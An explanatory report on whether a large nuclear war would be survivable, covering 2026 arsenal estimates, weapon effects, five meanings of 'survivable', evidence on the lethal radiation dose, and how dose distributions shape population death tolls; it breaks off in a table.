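# How Survivable a Large Nuclear War Would Be for Individuals, for Civilisation and for Humanity

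## The war in question and five meanings of "survivable"

A large nuclear war might kill billions of people, but humanity would very probably survive it. The world holds a little over 8 billion people. If a war and the hunger after it killed 5 billion of them, more than 3 billion would remain, about as many as were alive in 1960. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether such a war is survivable. Someone who calls it unsurvivable may be thinking of the 5 billion dead, their own chances or their own country, while someone who calls it survivable may be thinking of those who remain.

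In this report, a large nuclear war means an exchange between the United States and Russia, possibly joined by other countries, that uses a large part of their deployed weapons. The only nuclear weapons ever used in war are the two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any. What we know about a large exchange therefore comes from those two bombings, from weapons tests and accidents, and from models. The answers on survivability would be different for a war between India and Pakistan, or for a single weapon used on one city.

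### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them publish almost nothing about how many they have. Most published estimates come from one small team at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) is the team's running count, now updated to the start of 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same world totals. Because the same people produced both, the matching totals are not independent confirmation.

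| | All warheads | Usable stockpile | Deployed | On high alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 | about 900 (2012 estimate) |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 | about 900 (2012 estimate) |
| China | 620 | 620 | up to 34 | possibly a few, at times |
| All nine states | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 2,100–2,200 |

The first column includes retired warheads that await dismantling. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at the bases of the aircraft that would carry them, and the American figure includes about 100 bombs in Europe. Warheads on high alert are on missiles that crews can launch at short notice, within minutes in the case of Russia's silos and submarines. Nearly all of these are American or Russian, with a few British and French. The estimate of about 900 each for the United States and Russia is old. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), an American advocacy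 group, took it from work published in 2012.

The world had about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986, roughly six times the present total. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they had already retired. The usable stockpile is growing again. SIPRI's estimate of it rose by about 130 warheads during 2025, partly because SIPRI revised its assessment of Russia.

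China accounts for some of the growth. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think it stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its highest projection, 1,500 by 2035, is less than half the present American stockpile. If China joined a war between the United States and Russia now, it would add few warheads to the exchange but might add a great many people to those under attack.

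The sizes of the American and Russian forces could change, because the treaty that limited them has lapsed. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range weapons) and 700 deployed launchers from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the two countries' strategic weapons are now under no treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The deployed figures in the table exceed 1,550, but this doesn't imply a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and the table includes all the weapons stored at bomber bases.

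Either side could now take warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles that have room for more, which is known as uploading. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 percent. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, refilling the submarines would take months, and changing the land-based missiles would take several years. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines and, in time, up to 400 to its land-based missiles. If both countries went to the limit, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely. Uploading would leave the world total of 12,187 warheads unchanged, but it would raise the number that the two sides could launch in the first days, which chiefly determines the size of a large nuclear war.

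So far the evidence of a build-up is slight. Russia has said it will keep to the old limits for now, though its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, made this conditional on American restraint, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Washington turned down an informal extension. Within days the US Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

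The treaty's end also makes Russia's arsenal harder to estimate. Russia last supplied official figures for September 2022, when it declared 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers. Since then, outside analysts have had to rely on satellite images and official statements, and they expect their estimates to become less certain over time.

### How the weapons kill

A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy its explosion releases. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Most strategic warheads today yield between about a hundred and several hundred kilotons.

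Roughly half the energy of a weapon that bursts in the lower air goes into **blast**. The fireball drives a shock wave outward, followed by winds stronger than a hurricane's. Blast is usually measured by overpressure, the pressure above normal in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi brings down most ordinary houses. A human body can withstand several times that, so most people killed by blast die because a building falls on them, or because the wind throws them or throws something at them. The distance a given overpressure reaches grows only with the cube root of the yield, so eight well-spread 100-kiloton warheads can wreck twice the area that one 800-kiloton warhead can. The damage therefore depends on the number of warheads as well as their total yield.

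Another third or so of the energy leaves the fireball as **heat** and light. It arrives before the blast, burns exposed skin and sets fire to curtains, paper and dry leaves. Broken gas pipes and overturned stoves start more fires. Where enough fires merge, the hot air rises fast and draws in wind from every side, creating a firestorm that can kill people in basements that survived the blast. Fire is hard to predict because it depends on the weather and the buildings, so military planners have tended to count blast damage and leave fire out. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Senate, warned that real damage would therefore probably exceed military calculations.

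In the first minute the explosion also gives off neutrons and gamma rays, known as **prompt radiation**. Doctors measure the dose a body absorbs in grays (Gy) or in an older unit, the rad (1 Gy = 100 rad). They express the danger as the median lethal dose (LD50), the dose that kills half of the people who receive it. Air absorbs prompt radiation strongly, so with a warhead of several hundred kilotons the zone in which it would kill lies well inside the zone of collapsed buildings and deadly burns, and it adds few deaths. At Hiroshima the zones were closer together, and radiation killed many people who had survived the blast and fire.

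**Fallout** is radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. When a weapon explodes on or near the surface, the fireball sucks up earth and debris, and the radioactive remains of the bomb stick to the particles. The heavier particles come down within about a day, mostly downwind, and can give a lethal dose far from any target. Attacks on missile silos require explosions at ground level and so produce a great deal of this local fallout, while a weapon that bursts high above a city produces little. The radiation fades quickly at first, with the dose rate dropping about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of what it was at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth, so shelter matters most in the first days. Shelter is rated by its protection factor, the dose in the open divided by the dose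 inside. The finest particles climb into the upper atmosphere and come down over months or years as global fallout, which is too thinly spread to cause radiation sickness but enough to add to cancers.

The remaining causes of death would reach people whom the weapons had not injured. Soot from burning cities that reached the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, would block sunlight and **cool** the ground for years. Climate modellers disagree about how severe this nuclear winter would be. The cold would shorten growing seasons even in countries that took no part in the war. The **supply** of electricity, fuel, fertiliser and medicine would also break down, as would the trade that moves grain to places that cannot grow enough. Even before anyone had modelled the cooling, the Office of Technology Assessment expected conditions to get worse for some time after the last explosion.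 Survivors could live on stocks for a while, but if they were not producing as much as they used up and wore out by the time the stocks were gone, many more would die over the following months and years.

### What "survivable" can mean

A claim that a nuclear war is survivable is incomplete unless it specifies what the speaker is counting, in which population, by what date, and how much is enough. Officials, campaigners and scientists have made different choices on these points, often without stating them. Five meanings cover most uses of "survivable".

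| Meaning | What one counts | In which population | By what date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual survival | The probability that a given person is alive | People in that person's place and circumstances | Any stated time after the war | None built in: the answer is a probability |
| National survival | The share of people alive | One country | Any stated time after the war | Whatever share the speaker names |
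| National recovery | A working government and economy | One country that came under attack | Within a stated number of years | From bare self-support up to pre-war output |
| Survival of civilisation | Industrial society | Any large region of the world | During the war and after, or after a collapse of any length | It continues somewhere, or people regain it |
| Species survival | A human population able to reproduce itself | All of humanity | Indefinitely | Enough people, in contact with one another, to keep up their numbers |

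A person's chance of survival depends so heavily on where they are that an average over a country or the world is a poor guide to it. An office worker in central Moscow would have very different odds from a sheep farmer in Patagonia. The date at which survivors are counted matters just as much. Radiation doctors often count deaths only up to 60 days after exposure (hence LD50/60, the dose that kills half of those exposed within that time), and someone who is well on day 60 may still face the first failed harvest.

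National survival is hard to define because no fact determines where the threshold lies. If 60 percent of a country's people are alive, one person may say the country survived because the nation goes on, and another may say it did not because the other 40 percent are dead, even if both have the numbers right.

A nation can survive, by most people's thresholds, and still fail to recover. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a surviving nation to be far weaker than a count of its remaining people and factories would suggest, because machines would need materials and skills that might no longer exist. Its idea of viability gives a natural lowest threshold for recovery, which is that production at least equals consumption plus depreciation (the wearing-out of what people already have). A return to the pre-war standard of living is a much higher threshold. A country might become viable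 within a few years but regain its pre-war standard of living only after generations, or never.

Civilisation could survive in this sense even if every country that fought were destroyed. If the whole northern hemisphere were ruined, it would be enough for industry, science and large-scale government to carry on in South America or Australasia. This meaning also includes a collapse everywhere followed by a later recovery, which makes claims of survival hard to test. No event in the first century after the war could refute the claim that people would rebuild within a thousand years.

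Species survival is by far the easiest standard to meet, since it fails only if humans go extinct. Biologists' estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population tend to be in the hundreds or thousands. A war that killed 99.9 percent of humanity would leave about 8 million people. Whether the species lasted would also depend on where the survivors were, whether they could find food and one another, and what happened to them next.

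A further term, **existential catastrophe**, covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. It concerns the future of humanity as a whole, including people not yet born, and sets no time limit on recovery. An existential catastrophe could happen even if the species survived, for instance if the survivors never regained more than subsistence farming. A collapse from which people recovered after five centuries would be horrible by any other measure, but it would not qualify.

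How much this distinction matters depends on one's values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. He himself believed the second difference was very much greater, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. People who accept the same forecast of a war may therefore disagree about whether to call it survivable, depending on whether they share his view.

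An invented example shows how easily a verdict on survivability can be reversed. Suppose a country of 100 million people fights a nuclear war in a world of 8 billion. Blast, fire and radiation kill 30 million people in the country within 60 days, and hunger and disease kill another 40 million there over the next two years. Outside the country, 1.93 billion people die, almost all of hunger.

- At 60 days, 70 percent of the nation is alive, and a minister can say that most of it survived.
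- At two years, 30 percent is alive, and most of it did not.
- At two years, counting the whole world, 2 billion people are dead and 75 percent of humanity is alive.

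## Medical evidence on the dose that kills half of those exposed

Estimates of how many people radiation would kill in a nuclear war depend on the LD50/60, the dose that kills half of an equally exposed group within 60 days. Researchers cannot measure it by experiment in humans, and published values range from about 1.5 Gy to 7 Gy, enough to change a forecast of radiation deaths severalfold. Much of this variation arises because researchers have measured the dose at different points in and around the body and studied people in very different conditions, from hungry civilians in a ruined city to accident victims in specialist hospitals.

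Doses of a few grays (Gy) kill mainly by destroying the stem cells in the bone marrow that make new blood. The victim may vomit within hours and then feel well for a week or more while the old blood cells last. A shortage of white cells then makes ordinary infections dangerous, and a shortage of platelets, which help blood clot, causes bleeding. According to *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a brochure for physicians from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, doses above about 10 Gy also destroy the lining of the gut and usually kill within two weeks. Doses above about 50 Gy kill within three days. The LD50 therefore matters mostly for people who received between 1 and 10 Gy.

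The 60-day limit suits humans, who die of radiation more slowly than small laboratory animals. Fatally irradiated mice die within about 30 days. Eugene Cronkite, an American physician who had examined fallout victims, noted in *Acute Radiation Syndromes and Their Management* (1988) that in Japan deaths from infection were still common in the seventh week after the bombings.

### The S-shaped curve

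A graph of the share of people killed at each dose looks like a stretched S. It stays near zero up to about 1 Gy, climbs through the middle and levels off just below 100 percent. The usual explanation is that each person has a limit, the smallest dose that would kill them, and that limits differ from one person to the next. If the logarithms of those limits follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of a group that dies at dose D is

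P(D) = Φ[(ln D − ln LD50)/σ]

ln is the natural logarithm, Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point, and σ measures how widely the limits vary. Statisticians call this the log-probit form. When D equals the LD50, the bracket is zero. Half of the bell curve lies to the left of zero, so half the group dies.

Suppose the LD50 is 4 Gy and everyone receives 3 Gy. The natural logarithm of 3 minus that of 4 is −0.288, which is then divided by σ, a measure of how much the lethal dose varies from person to person. If σ is 0.25, the result is −1.15. About 12 percent of a standard normal distribution lies below that value, so about 12 percent of the group dies. If σ is 0.6, the result is −0.48 and about 32 percent die.

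| Dose to everyone in the group | Deaths if σ = 0.25 | Deaths if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gy | almost none | 1% |
| 2 Gy | 0.3% | 12% |
| 3 Gy | 12% | 32% |
| 4 Gy (the LD50) | 50% | 50% |
| 5 Gy | 81% | 65% |
| 6 Gy | 95% | 75% |
| 8 Gy | 99.7% | 88% |

Two experts could agree that the LD50 is 4 Gy and still differ more than fortyfold in their estimates of deaths at 2 Gy. Estimates at low doses matter a great deal in a fallout zone, where the lightly contaminated area is much larger than the heavily contaminated one.

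Reference works tend to assume a steep dose-mortality curve. Nuclear Power, an educational website, lists 2.5, 5 and 8 sieverts as the doses that kill 1, 50 and 99 percent of people (for gamma rays a sievert equals a gray), which implies a σ of between 0.2 and 0.3. The curves for laboratory animals are even steeper. In *Acute Radiation Mortality in a Nuclear War*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1986) pointed out that with purebred mice a 30 percent error in the LD50 can make the difference between nearly all surviving and nearly all dying. The human curve he derived from Hiroshima was almost five times less steep.

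Fujita, Kato and Schull (1987), in *The LD50 associated with exposure to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, also found a shallow curve. They worked at the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese and American institute that follows the survivors of both bombs. They thought the reasons included the greater genetic variety of humans, the difficulty of separating radiation deaths from deaths by burns and wounds, and errors in the estimated doses.

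Errors in dose can by themselves flatten a curve a good deal. If the true σ were 0.25 and people's real doses scattered around the estimated ones with a spread of 0.4 on the same logarithmic scale, the fitted σ would be about 0.47 (the square root of 0.25² + 0.4²). The shallow curve from Hiroshima is therefore weak evidence that the dose people can survive varies that much from person to person. It may still be the right curve for forecasting, because a forecaster doesn't know people's exact doses either. The LD50 is less affected by this problem. Fujita and colleagues found that it hardly changed when they fitted different curves, whereas the dose that kills 95 percent changed substantially.

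### Where the human figures come from

Most of the data on people with good medical records come from radiation accidents, but most accidents involved few people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries' safety rules follow, listed the main cases in *Early and Late Effects of Radiation in Normal Tissues and Organs* (2012). Ten people received high doses from an abandoned radiotherapy source at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987, three at a sterilising plant in San Salvador in 1989, and three at a nuclear fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999. Many more were exposed at Chernobyl, where 214 people received from 1 Gy to more than 13 Gy.

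Almost all of these patients had intensive treatment. At Chernobyl, 15 of the 22 emergency workers who received roughly 4.2 to 6.4 Gy survived, but only one of the 21 who received more than that. Accidents also tend to irradiate the body unevenly, and marrow that escapes can restart blood production. In the 1980s, British estimates of radiation deaths in a nuclear war used an LD50 of 600 rad (6 Gy) to the marrow, based mainly on accident victims. Rotblat objected that few people in a nuclear war would have intensive treatment.

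Data from cancer patients who received whole-body irradiation gave a much lower figure, about 250 rad to the marrow. Other researchers dismissed it, arguing that sick people could not represent the general population.

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had expected, and radioactive fallout ash landed on inhabited atolls downwind in the Marshall Islands. The people of Rongelap received about 175 roentgens (r, an older unit for gamma rays measured in air, close in size to a rad) in the two days or so before the US military evacuated them. Many vomited, and their white cells and platelets fell sharply, but none died of radiation sickness. In *Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (1956), Cronkite, Victor Bond and Charles Dunham used the blood counts to estimate that the first deaths would occur at about 225 r and that the LD50 was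 about 350 r, but they warned that the error was very large. In *Effects of Fallout Radiation on Human Beings*, Cronkite and Bond later gave a revised average of 1.90 Gy for Rongelap, compared with 0.80 Gy for the people on nearby Ailinginae and 0.14 Gy for those on Utirik.

The value of 350 r was lower than the 400 or 450 r given in textbooks at the time, partly because fallout covers the ground all round a person and its gamma rays enter the body from many directions. For the same reading in air, this produces a dose at the centre of the body about 50 percent higher than a single narrow beam would. Cronkite, Bond and Dunham concluded that one human LD50 for all conditions of exposure was "essentially meaningless".

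The familiar figure of 450 rad had a weak basis. According to Cronkite, someone asked a large number of radiologists in 1947 what they thought the LD50 was, and their widely varying answers averaged close to 450 rad. The British radiobiologist R. H. Mole reviewed the evidence in 1984 and also arrived at about 4.5 Gy (450 rad).

Cronkite made his own estimate in 1988 from little evidence. He assumed that 50 rad more than the Rongelap dose, or about 225 rad, would kill 5 to 10 percent of people. He then used the slope of the dose-mortality curve for dogs, which put 90 percent mortality at about 500 rad. He took the midpoint of these two doses, about 360 rad at the middle of the body, as the dose that would kill half. He offered this as a first guess for people with no burns, wounds or effective treatment. On the logarithmic scale of the formula above, the midpoint would be about 335 rad.

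### Rotblat's study of Hiroshima

By far the largest group of people ever to receive lethal doses was in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers had set these victims aside because they doubted that anyone could separate deaths by radiation from deaths by blast and heat. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked two Japanese teams to try. One team, led by the physician T. Ohkita, produced a survey of people who had been inside Japanese-style houses in Hiroshima, at distances from under 600 to 1,300 metres from the hypocentre (the point on the ground directly below the explosion). Rotblat did his own analysis of this survey.

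The houses held 1,216 people, of whom 451 died on the first day. Another 201 died over the next two months, or 26 percent of the 765 who survived the first day.

Rotblat's estimate depends on his claim that radiation caused most of the 201 later deaths, which he supported partly by their timing. In the survey group, the number of deaths rose to a peak about ten days after the explosion and then gradually fell. Among the city's victims as a whole, most of whom were in the open, the daily number of deaths halved every six days after the first day. Mice given doses near their LD50 showed the same rise and fall as the people in the houses, over a shorter period of 30 days.

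Mortality after the first day fell 2.2 times as steeply with distance as mortality on the first day. Radiation from the Hiroshima bomb weakened very quickly with distance, so the steeper fall also suggests that radiation was the main cause of the later deaths.

At a distance of 892 metres, plus or minus 11 metres, half of those who survived the first day later died. Including the first day's dead would have increased the distance to 1,022 metres. Rotblat needed three quantities to convert 892 metres into a dose: the strength of the radiation in the open at that distance, the fraction that passed through the walls and roof of a Japanese house, and the fraction of that which reached the bone marrow. He took all three from a joint American and Japanese project that was still recalculating the doses from both bombs. From these he calculated an LD50 of 154 rad to the marrow, about a quarter of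 the British planning figure.

Fallout calculations usually give the dose at the surface of the body, of which 75 to 80 percent reaches the marrow. Fallout also delivers its dose over hours or days, which the body tolerates a little better than the same dose received at once, so Rotblat raised the lethal dose by 10 percent. With both adjustments, 154 rad to the marrow becomes about 220 rad at the body surface.

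Ohkita and Rotblat argued again for a lower LD50 in *Biological effects of nuclear war*, an annex to WHO's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987). The annex put the LD50 at a third to a half of the value assumed in earlier work, and concluded that radiation would kill considerably more people in a nuclear war than previously thought.

There are good reasons to doubt the number. Anyone inside a wooden house less than a kilometre from the explosion was likely to have wounds or burns, and some who died in the second or third week would have lived if radiation had been their only injury. *Identifying radiation-induced symptoms from an interview survey* (2025) analyses Nagasaki data in which 41 of the 2,681 people with estimated doses below 0.5 Gy had died by the time of the survey. Those deaths had other causes, because a dose that small does not kill within weeks. The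 people of Hiroshima were also undernourished before and after the bomb, which weakens resistance to infection.

Rotblat accepted that hunger might explain his low result. He added that burns and wounds may also impair the immune response, which would lower the LD50 in wartime even without hunger. For forecasting deaths in a war, an LD50 that already includes the effects of hunger and injury may be more useful than one for healthy, well-fed people. But a forecaster who uses 154 rad and then adds a separate allowance for wounded people who die of moderate doses will count some of the dead twice.

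Rotblat's dose estimates were less certain than his estimate of the distance. The margin of 11 metres reflects only how well the curve fits the deaths, and excludes any error in the radiation strength or in the shielding provided by the houses. Rotblat expected the final dose calculations to change little, but the LD50 rose considerably when other researchers used them.

### Later estimates and official values

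Fujita and colleagues reanalysed the Hiroshima data with the finished 1986 dose system. They estimated an LD50 of 2.2 to 2.6 Gy to the marrow, counting first-day deaths and later deaths from burns and other injuries. Other researchers had suggested that including such deaths makes the LD50 about 17.5 percent too low. Correcting for that gave 2.7 to 3.1 Gy, which Fujita's group considered the best estimate. The same correction would raise Rotblat's 154 rad only to about 180, so most of the remaining gap must come from the doses or from differences between the groups.

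Levin, Young and Stohler (1992), in *Estimation of median human lethal radiation dose*, dealt with the problem of wounds more directly by studying 75 people, mostly young adults, who had been inside two concrete buildings that remained standing. None had burns or serious injuries, and none received treatment for radiation sickness. Some died between the second and sixtieth day, and the others lived longer. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated the dose to each person's marrow with a computer model of the buildings. The LD50 was 2.9 Gy on a logarithmic dose scale and 3.4 Gy on a linear one. The group is small, but excluding wounded people removes the strongest objection to the Hiroshima figures, and the result is still close to 3 Gy.

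The Radiation Effects Research Foundation revised its dose estimates again in 2002. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (Ozasa, Grant and Kodama, 2018) gives an LD50/60 of 2.9 to 3.3 Gy to the marrow using the revised doses. After three rounds of dose calculations, the Japanese evidence supports a value about twice Rotblat's and half the old British one.

Official values are mostly somewhat higher. The ICRP puts the LD50/60 at 3.3 to 4.5 Gy without medical care and 6 to 7 Gy with it. The *Fact Sheet for Medical Providers* from REAC/TS, the American centre that advises doctors on radiation accidents, gives about 3.5 to 4.0 Gy for healthy young adults without treatment. The CDC's range is 2.5 to 5 Gy, with some deaths possible from 1.2 Gy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Lethal dose (LD)* gives 4 to 5 sieverts but still counts deaths over only 30 days. This misses people who die in the second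 month, so it should produce a higher LD50. Strom's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003) gives 4.5 Gy with minimal medical care, measured in the open air where the person would have stood.

| Source | Whom the value describes | Where the dose applies | LD50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | People in houses, Hiroshima | Marrow | 1.5 Gy |
| Fujita and colleagues | Hiroshima, corrected for burns and wounds | Marrow | 2.7–3.1 Gy |
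| Levin and colleagues | Uninjured people in concrete buildings, Nagasaki | Marrow | 2.9–3.4 Gy |
| Ozasa and colleagues | Atomic bomb victims, newer doses | Marrow | 2.9–3.3 Gy |
| Cronkite | Extrapolation from Marshall Islanders and dogs | Middle of the body | 3.6 Gy |
| REAC/TS | Healthy young adults, no treatment | Whole body | 3.5–4.0 Gy |
| ICRP | Mixed human data, no treatment | Whole body | 3.3–4.5 Gy |
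| Strom | General, minimal care | Open air | 4.5 Gy |
| ICRP | Mixed human data, with treatment | Whole body | 6–7 Gy |

Some of these disagreements disappear when all the doses are converted to marrow doses. Rotblat assumed that 75 to 80 percent of the dose at the body surface reaches the marrow. If the same share of the dose in air does, Strom's 4.5 Gy is about 3.5 Gy to the marrow. For untreated and otherwise uninjured people, a marrow dose of 3 to 4 Gy fits nearly all the evidence. The figure is probably lower for a hungry and injured population, but nobody knows well by how much.

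### What raises or lowers the figure

Treatment makes the largest difference to the LD50. Antibiotics and transfusions keep a patient alive until the marrow recovers, and can roughly double the dose that people survive. Cronkite reported that in dogs they raised the LD50 from about 300 rad to a little over 400 and made the mortality curve almost vertical, because treatment saves nearly all the animals at moderate doses and none at very high ones. At Chernobyl, 14 of 28 patients with very severe marrow damage began making blood again without a transplant. A large nuclear war would produce far more patients than the surviving hospitals could take, so the untreated values apply to most of the people under attack.

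A given dose does less harm when it arrives slowly, because the marrow has time to regrow. Rotblat estimated from animal experiments that spreading a dose evenly over 24 hours raises the LD50 by about 40 percent. For fallout he allowed only 10 percent, because so much of the first day's dose arrives in the first few hours. The effect is much greater over longer periods. *Dose-Rate Dependence of High-Dose Health Effects in Humans from Photon Radiation* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2005) gives an LD50 that rises from about 3 Gy at very high dose rates to more than 10 Gy over several months. One person lived at least 19 years after receiving between 9 and 17 Gy over 106 days. The ICRP considers 4 to 8 Gy in a week, or 10 to 14 Gy over one to three months, likely to be tolerable. Someone who avoids the intense radiation of the first days can therefore survive a total dose that would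 have killed them if received in an afternoon.

Age and health also affect the lethal dose, though the human data on this are limited. The European Nuclear Society's *Lethal dose* allows for the greater sensitivity of some groups. But many estimates, like the REAC/TS one, apply only to healthy young adults, and a city also contains infants, old people and the sick. Wartime Hiroshima and Nagasaki had unusually few men in their twenties and thirties because many were away in the military, so the civilians there were probably frailer on average than the people exposed in a typical accident.

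The main concern in a war would be **combined injury**, which is radiation exposure together with burns or wounds. Radiation suppresses the immune system just as a burn or open wound lets bacteria in, and it slows healing. A person may die from a burn combined with a dose of 1.5 Gy when they would probably have survived either alone. REAC/TS advises doctors to move such patients up one or two categories of urgency and to expect worse outcomes. Rotblat and two colleagues suggested treating any dose above 100 rad (1 Gy) as a radiation injury in wartime. On that approach, total direct and indirect deaths would depend less on the exact LD50, because many victims would die at doses well below it.

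### One bomb on London

In 1985 Patricia Lindop, Rotblat and P. Webber tested how much the choice of LD50 changes an estimate of deaths. They calculated the radiation deaths from a single one-megaton bomb on London, using LD50s from 300 to 800 rad and protection factors from 1 (everyone in the open) to 20. A simple formula that Rotblat gave in his 1986 chapter fits their results:

N = 4 million × (PD)^(−2/3)

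N is the number of deaths, P the protection factor and D the LD50. The formula uses the product PD because a person whose shelter cuts the dose by a factor of P receives the LD50 when the dose outside is P times the LD50. Doubling everyone's protection would therefore save as many lives as doubling the LD50. Because of the exponent, deaths fall more slowly than PD rises, so an eightfold increase in PD cuts them to a quarter.

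Rotblat wrote his doses in rads, but his formula reproduces his results only if D is in grays. At a protection factor of 5 and an LD50 of 6 Gy, PD is 30 and the formula gives about 414,000 deaths. At an LD50 of 1.5 Gy, PD is 7.5 and it gives about 1,044,000. The difference of about 630,000 matches his statement that the lower LD50 would add more than half a million deaths. With D in rads, the two totals would be about 19,000 and 48,000. In either unit, cutting the LD50 to a quarter multiplies the deaths by 4^(2/3), or about 2.5.

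| Protection factor | LD50 of 6 Gy | LD50 of 3 Gy | LD50 of 1.5 Gy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 414,000 | 658,000 | 1,044,000 |
| 10 | 261,000 | 414,000 | 658,000 |
| 20 | 164,000 | 261,000 | 414,000 |

Lowering the LD50 from the old British value to the 3 Gy that the later Japanese studies support raises the deaths by about 60 percent. Raising the protection factor from 5 to 20, with the LD50 unchanged, cuts them by 60 percent. The total also depends on the height and yield of the explosion. A high burst would leave hardly any local fallout. After a ground-level burst, according to the WHO report, the area receiving a given intensity of fallout grows roughly in proportion to the yield, and most of today's strategic warheads have lower yields than the one in this calculation.

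An LD50 alone helps estimate the chance of survival for someone whose dose is known. If the LD50 is 3 Gy to the marrow, and 1,000 uninjured people each receive that dose at once and get no treatment, about 500 of them will die within 60 days. Estimating a nation's death toll also requires wind data, a map of where people live and an assumption about how well their buildings shield them. A single average dose isn't enough, because in a real attack one town may receive 10 Gy and the next one nothing. The LD50 also excludes deaths from cancer twenty years later.

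## How one person's odds relate to the fate of a population

The number of deaths in a town or a country depends on how many people received each dose. Multiplying the share killed at each dose by the share of people who received it, and adding up the results, gives the mortality of the whole population:

M = ∫ P(D) f(D) dD

P(D) is the dose-response curve and f(D) is the distribution of doses, so f(D) dD is the share of people whose dose lies in a narrow band around D. If people receive only a few different doses, the integral becomes a sum.

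Suppose the LD50 is 4 Gy in a town of 10,000 people. Fallout gives 9,000 of them a dose of 1 Gy and the other 1,000, who live under the plume, 40 Gy. About 10 percent of the town dies, although the mean dose, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 Gy, would kill more than half if everyone received it. Everyone under the plume dies, but at most 1 percent of the other 9,000 do, even on the shallower of the two dose-response curves in the last section (σ = 0.6). A dose of 10 Gy would have killed just as many people under the plume, so three-quarters of the radiation there caused no additional deaths.

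Uneven doses can also raise the number of deaths. If everyone in the town received 1 Gy, almost nobody would die. If a tenth of them received 10 Gy and the rest none, the mean would still be 1 Gy, but nearly a tenth of the town would die.

| Doses in the town (LD50 of 4 Gy) | Mean dose | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives 4 Gy | 4 Gy | 50% |
| Everyone receives 4.9 Gy | 4.9 Gy | 63–79% |
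| 90% receive 1 Gy, 10% receive 40 Gy | 4.9 Gy | 10–11% |
| Everyone receives 1 Gy | 1 Gy | 0–1% |
| 90% receive nothing, 10% receive 10 Gy | 1 Gy | 9–10% |

The ranges cover σ from 0.25 to 0.6.

Doses in a real attack vary even more widely. *Free-in-air kerma*, a table from RERF, the institute that follows the atomic bomb survivors, gives the gamma dose in the open at Hiroshima as 35 Gy at half a kilometre from the hypocentre, 3.9 Gy at 1 kilometre and 0.07 Gy at 2 kilometres. An ordinary wooden house cut the dose by more than half, so someone indoors could have had a much better chance than a neighbour outside.

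Shelter has the same effect on fallout doses. In *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) calculated deaths from hypothetical Soviet attacks on the United States, assuming that half the population had a protection factor of 3, roughly that of a house, and half a factor of 10, as in a basement. The table applies these factors to three levels of fallout, with an LD50 of 350 rad (3.5 Gy). The doses allow for the body repairing some of the damage.

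| Dose in the open | People with a factor of 3 | People with a factor of 10 | Deaths in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 rad | 1,167 rad, nearly all die | 350 rad, half die | about 75% |
| 1,050 rad | 350 rad, half die | 105 rad, almost none die | about 25% |
| 300 rad | 100 rad, almost none die | 30 rad, none die | almost none |

In the middle row, the average dose indoors is about 228 rad. If everyone received that dose, about 4 percent would die according to a curve with σ = 0.25, which is a sixth of the figure obtained by calculating deaths separately for the two groups.

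### A national percentage and one person's chances

An average can hide large differences in risk even within one city. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Bomb Damage of Hiroshima*, drawing on a 1956 medical study, lists 68,000 dead among the city's 256,300 people, or 27 percent. The death rate was 86 percent within 1 kilometre of the hypocentre, 27 percent from 1 to 2.5 kilometres, and 2 percent from 2.5 to 5 kilometres.

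A whole country varies more than one city. In the invented country below, a nuclear war kills half of 100 million people.

| Where people are | Shelter | People | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities under attack | Good | 30 million | 80% | 24 million |
| Cities under attack | Poor | 10 million | 95% | 9.5 million |
| Areas of heavy fallout | Good | 10 million | 10% | 1 million |
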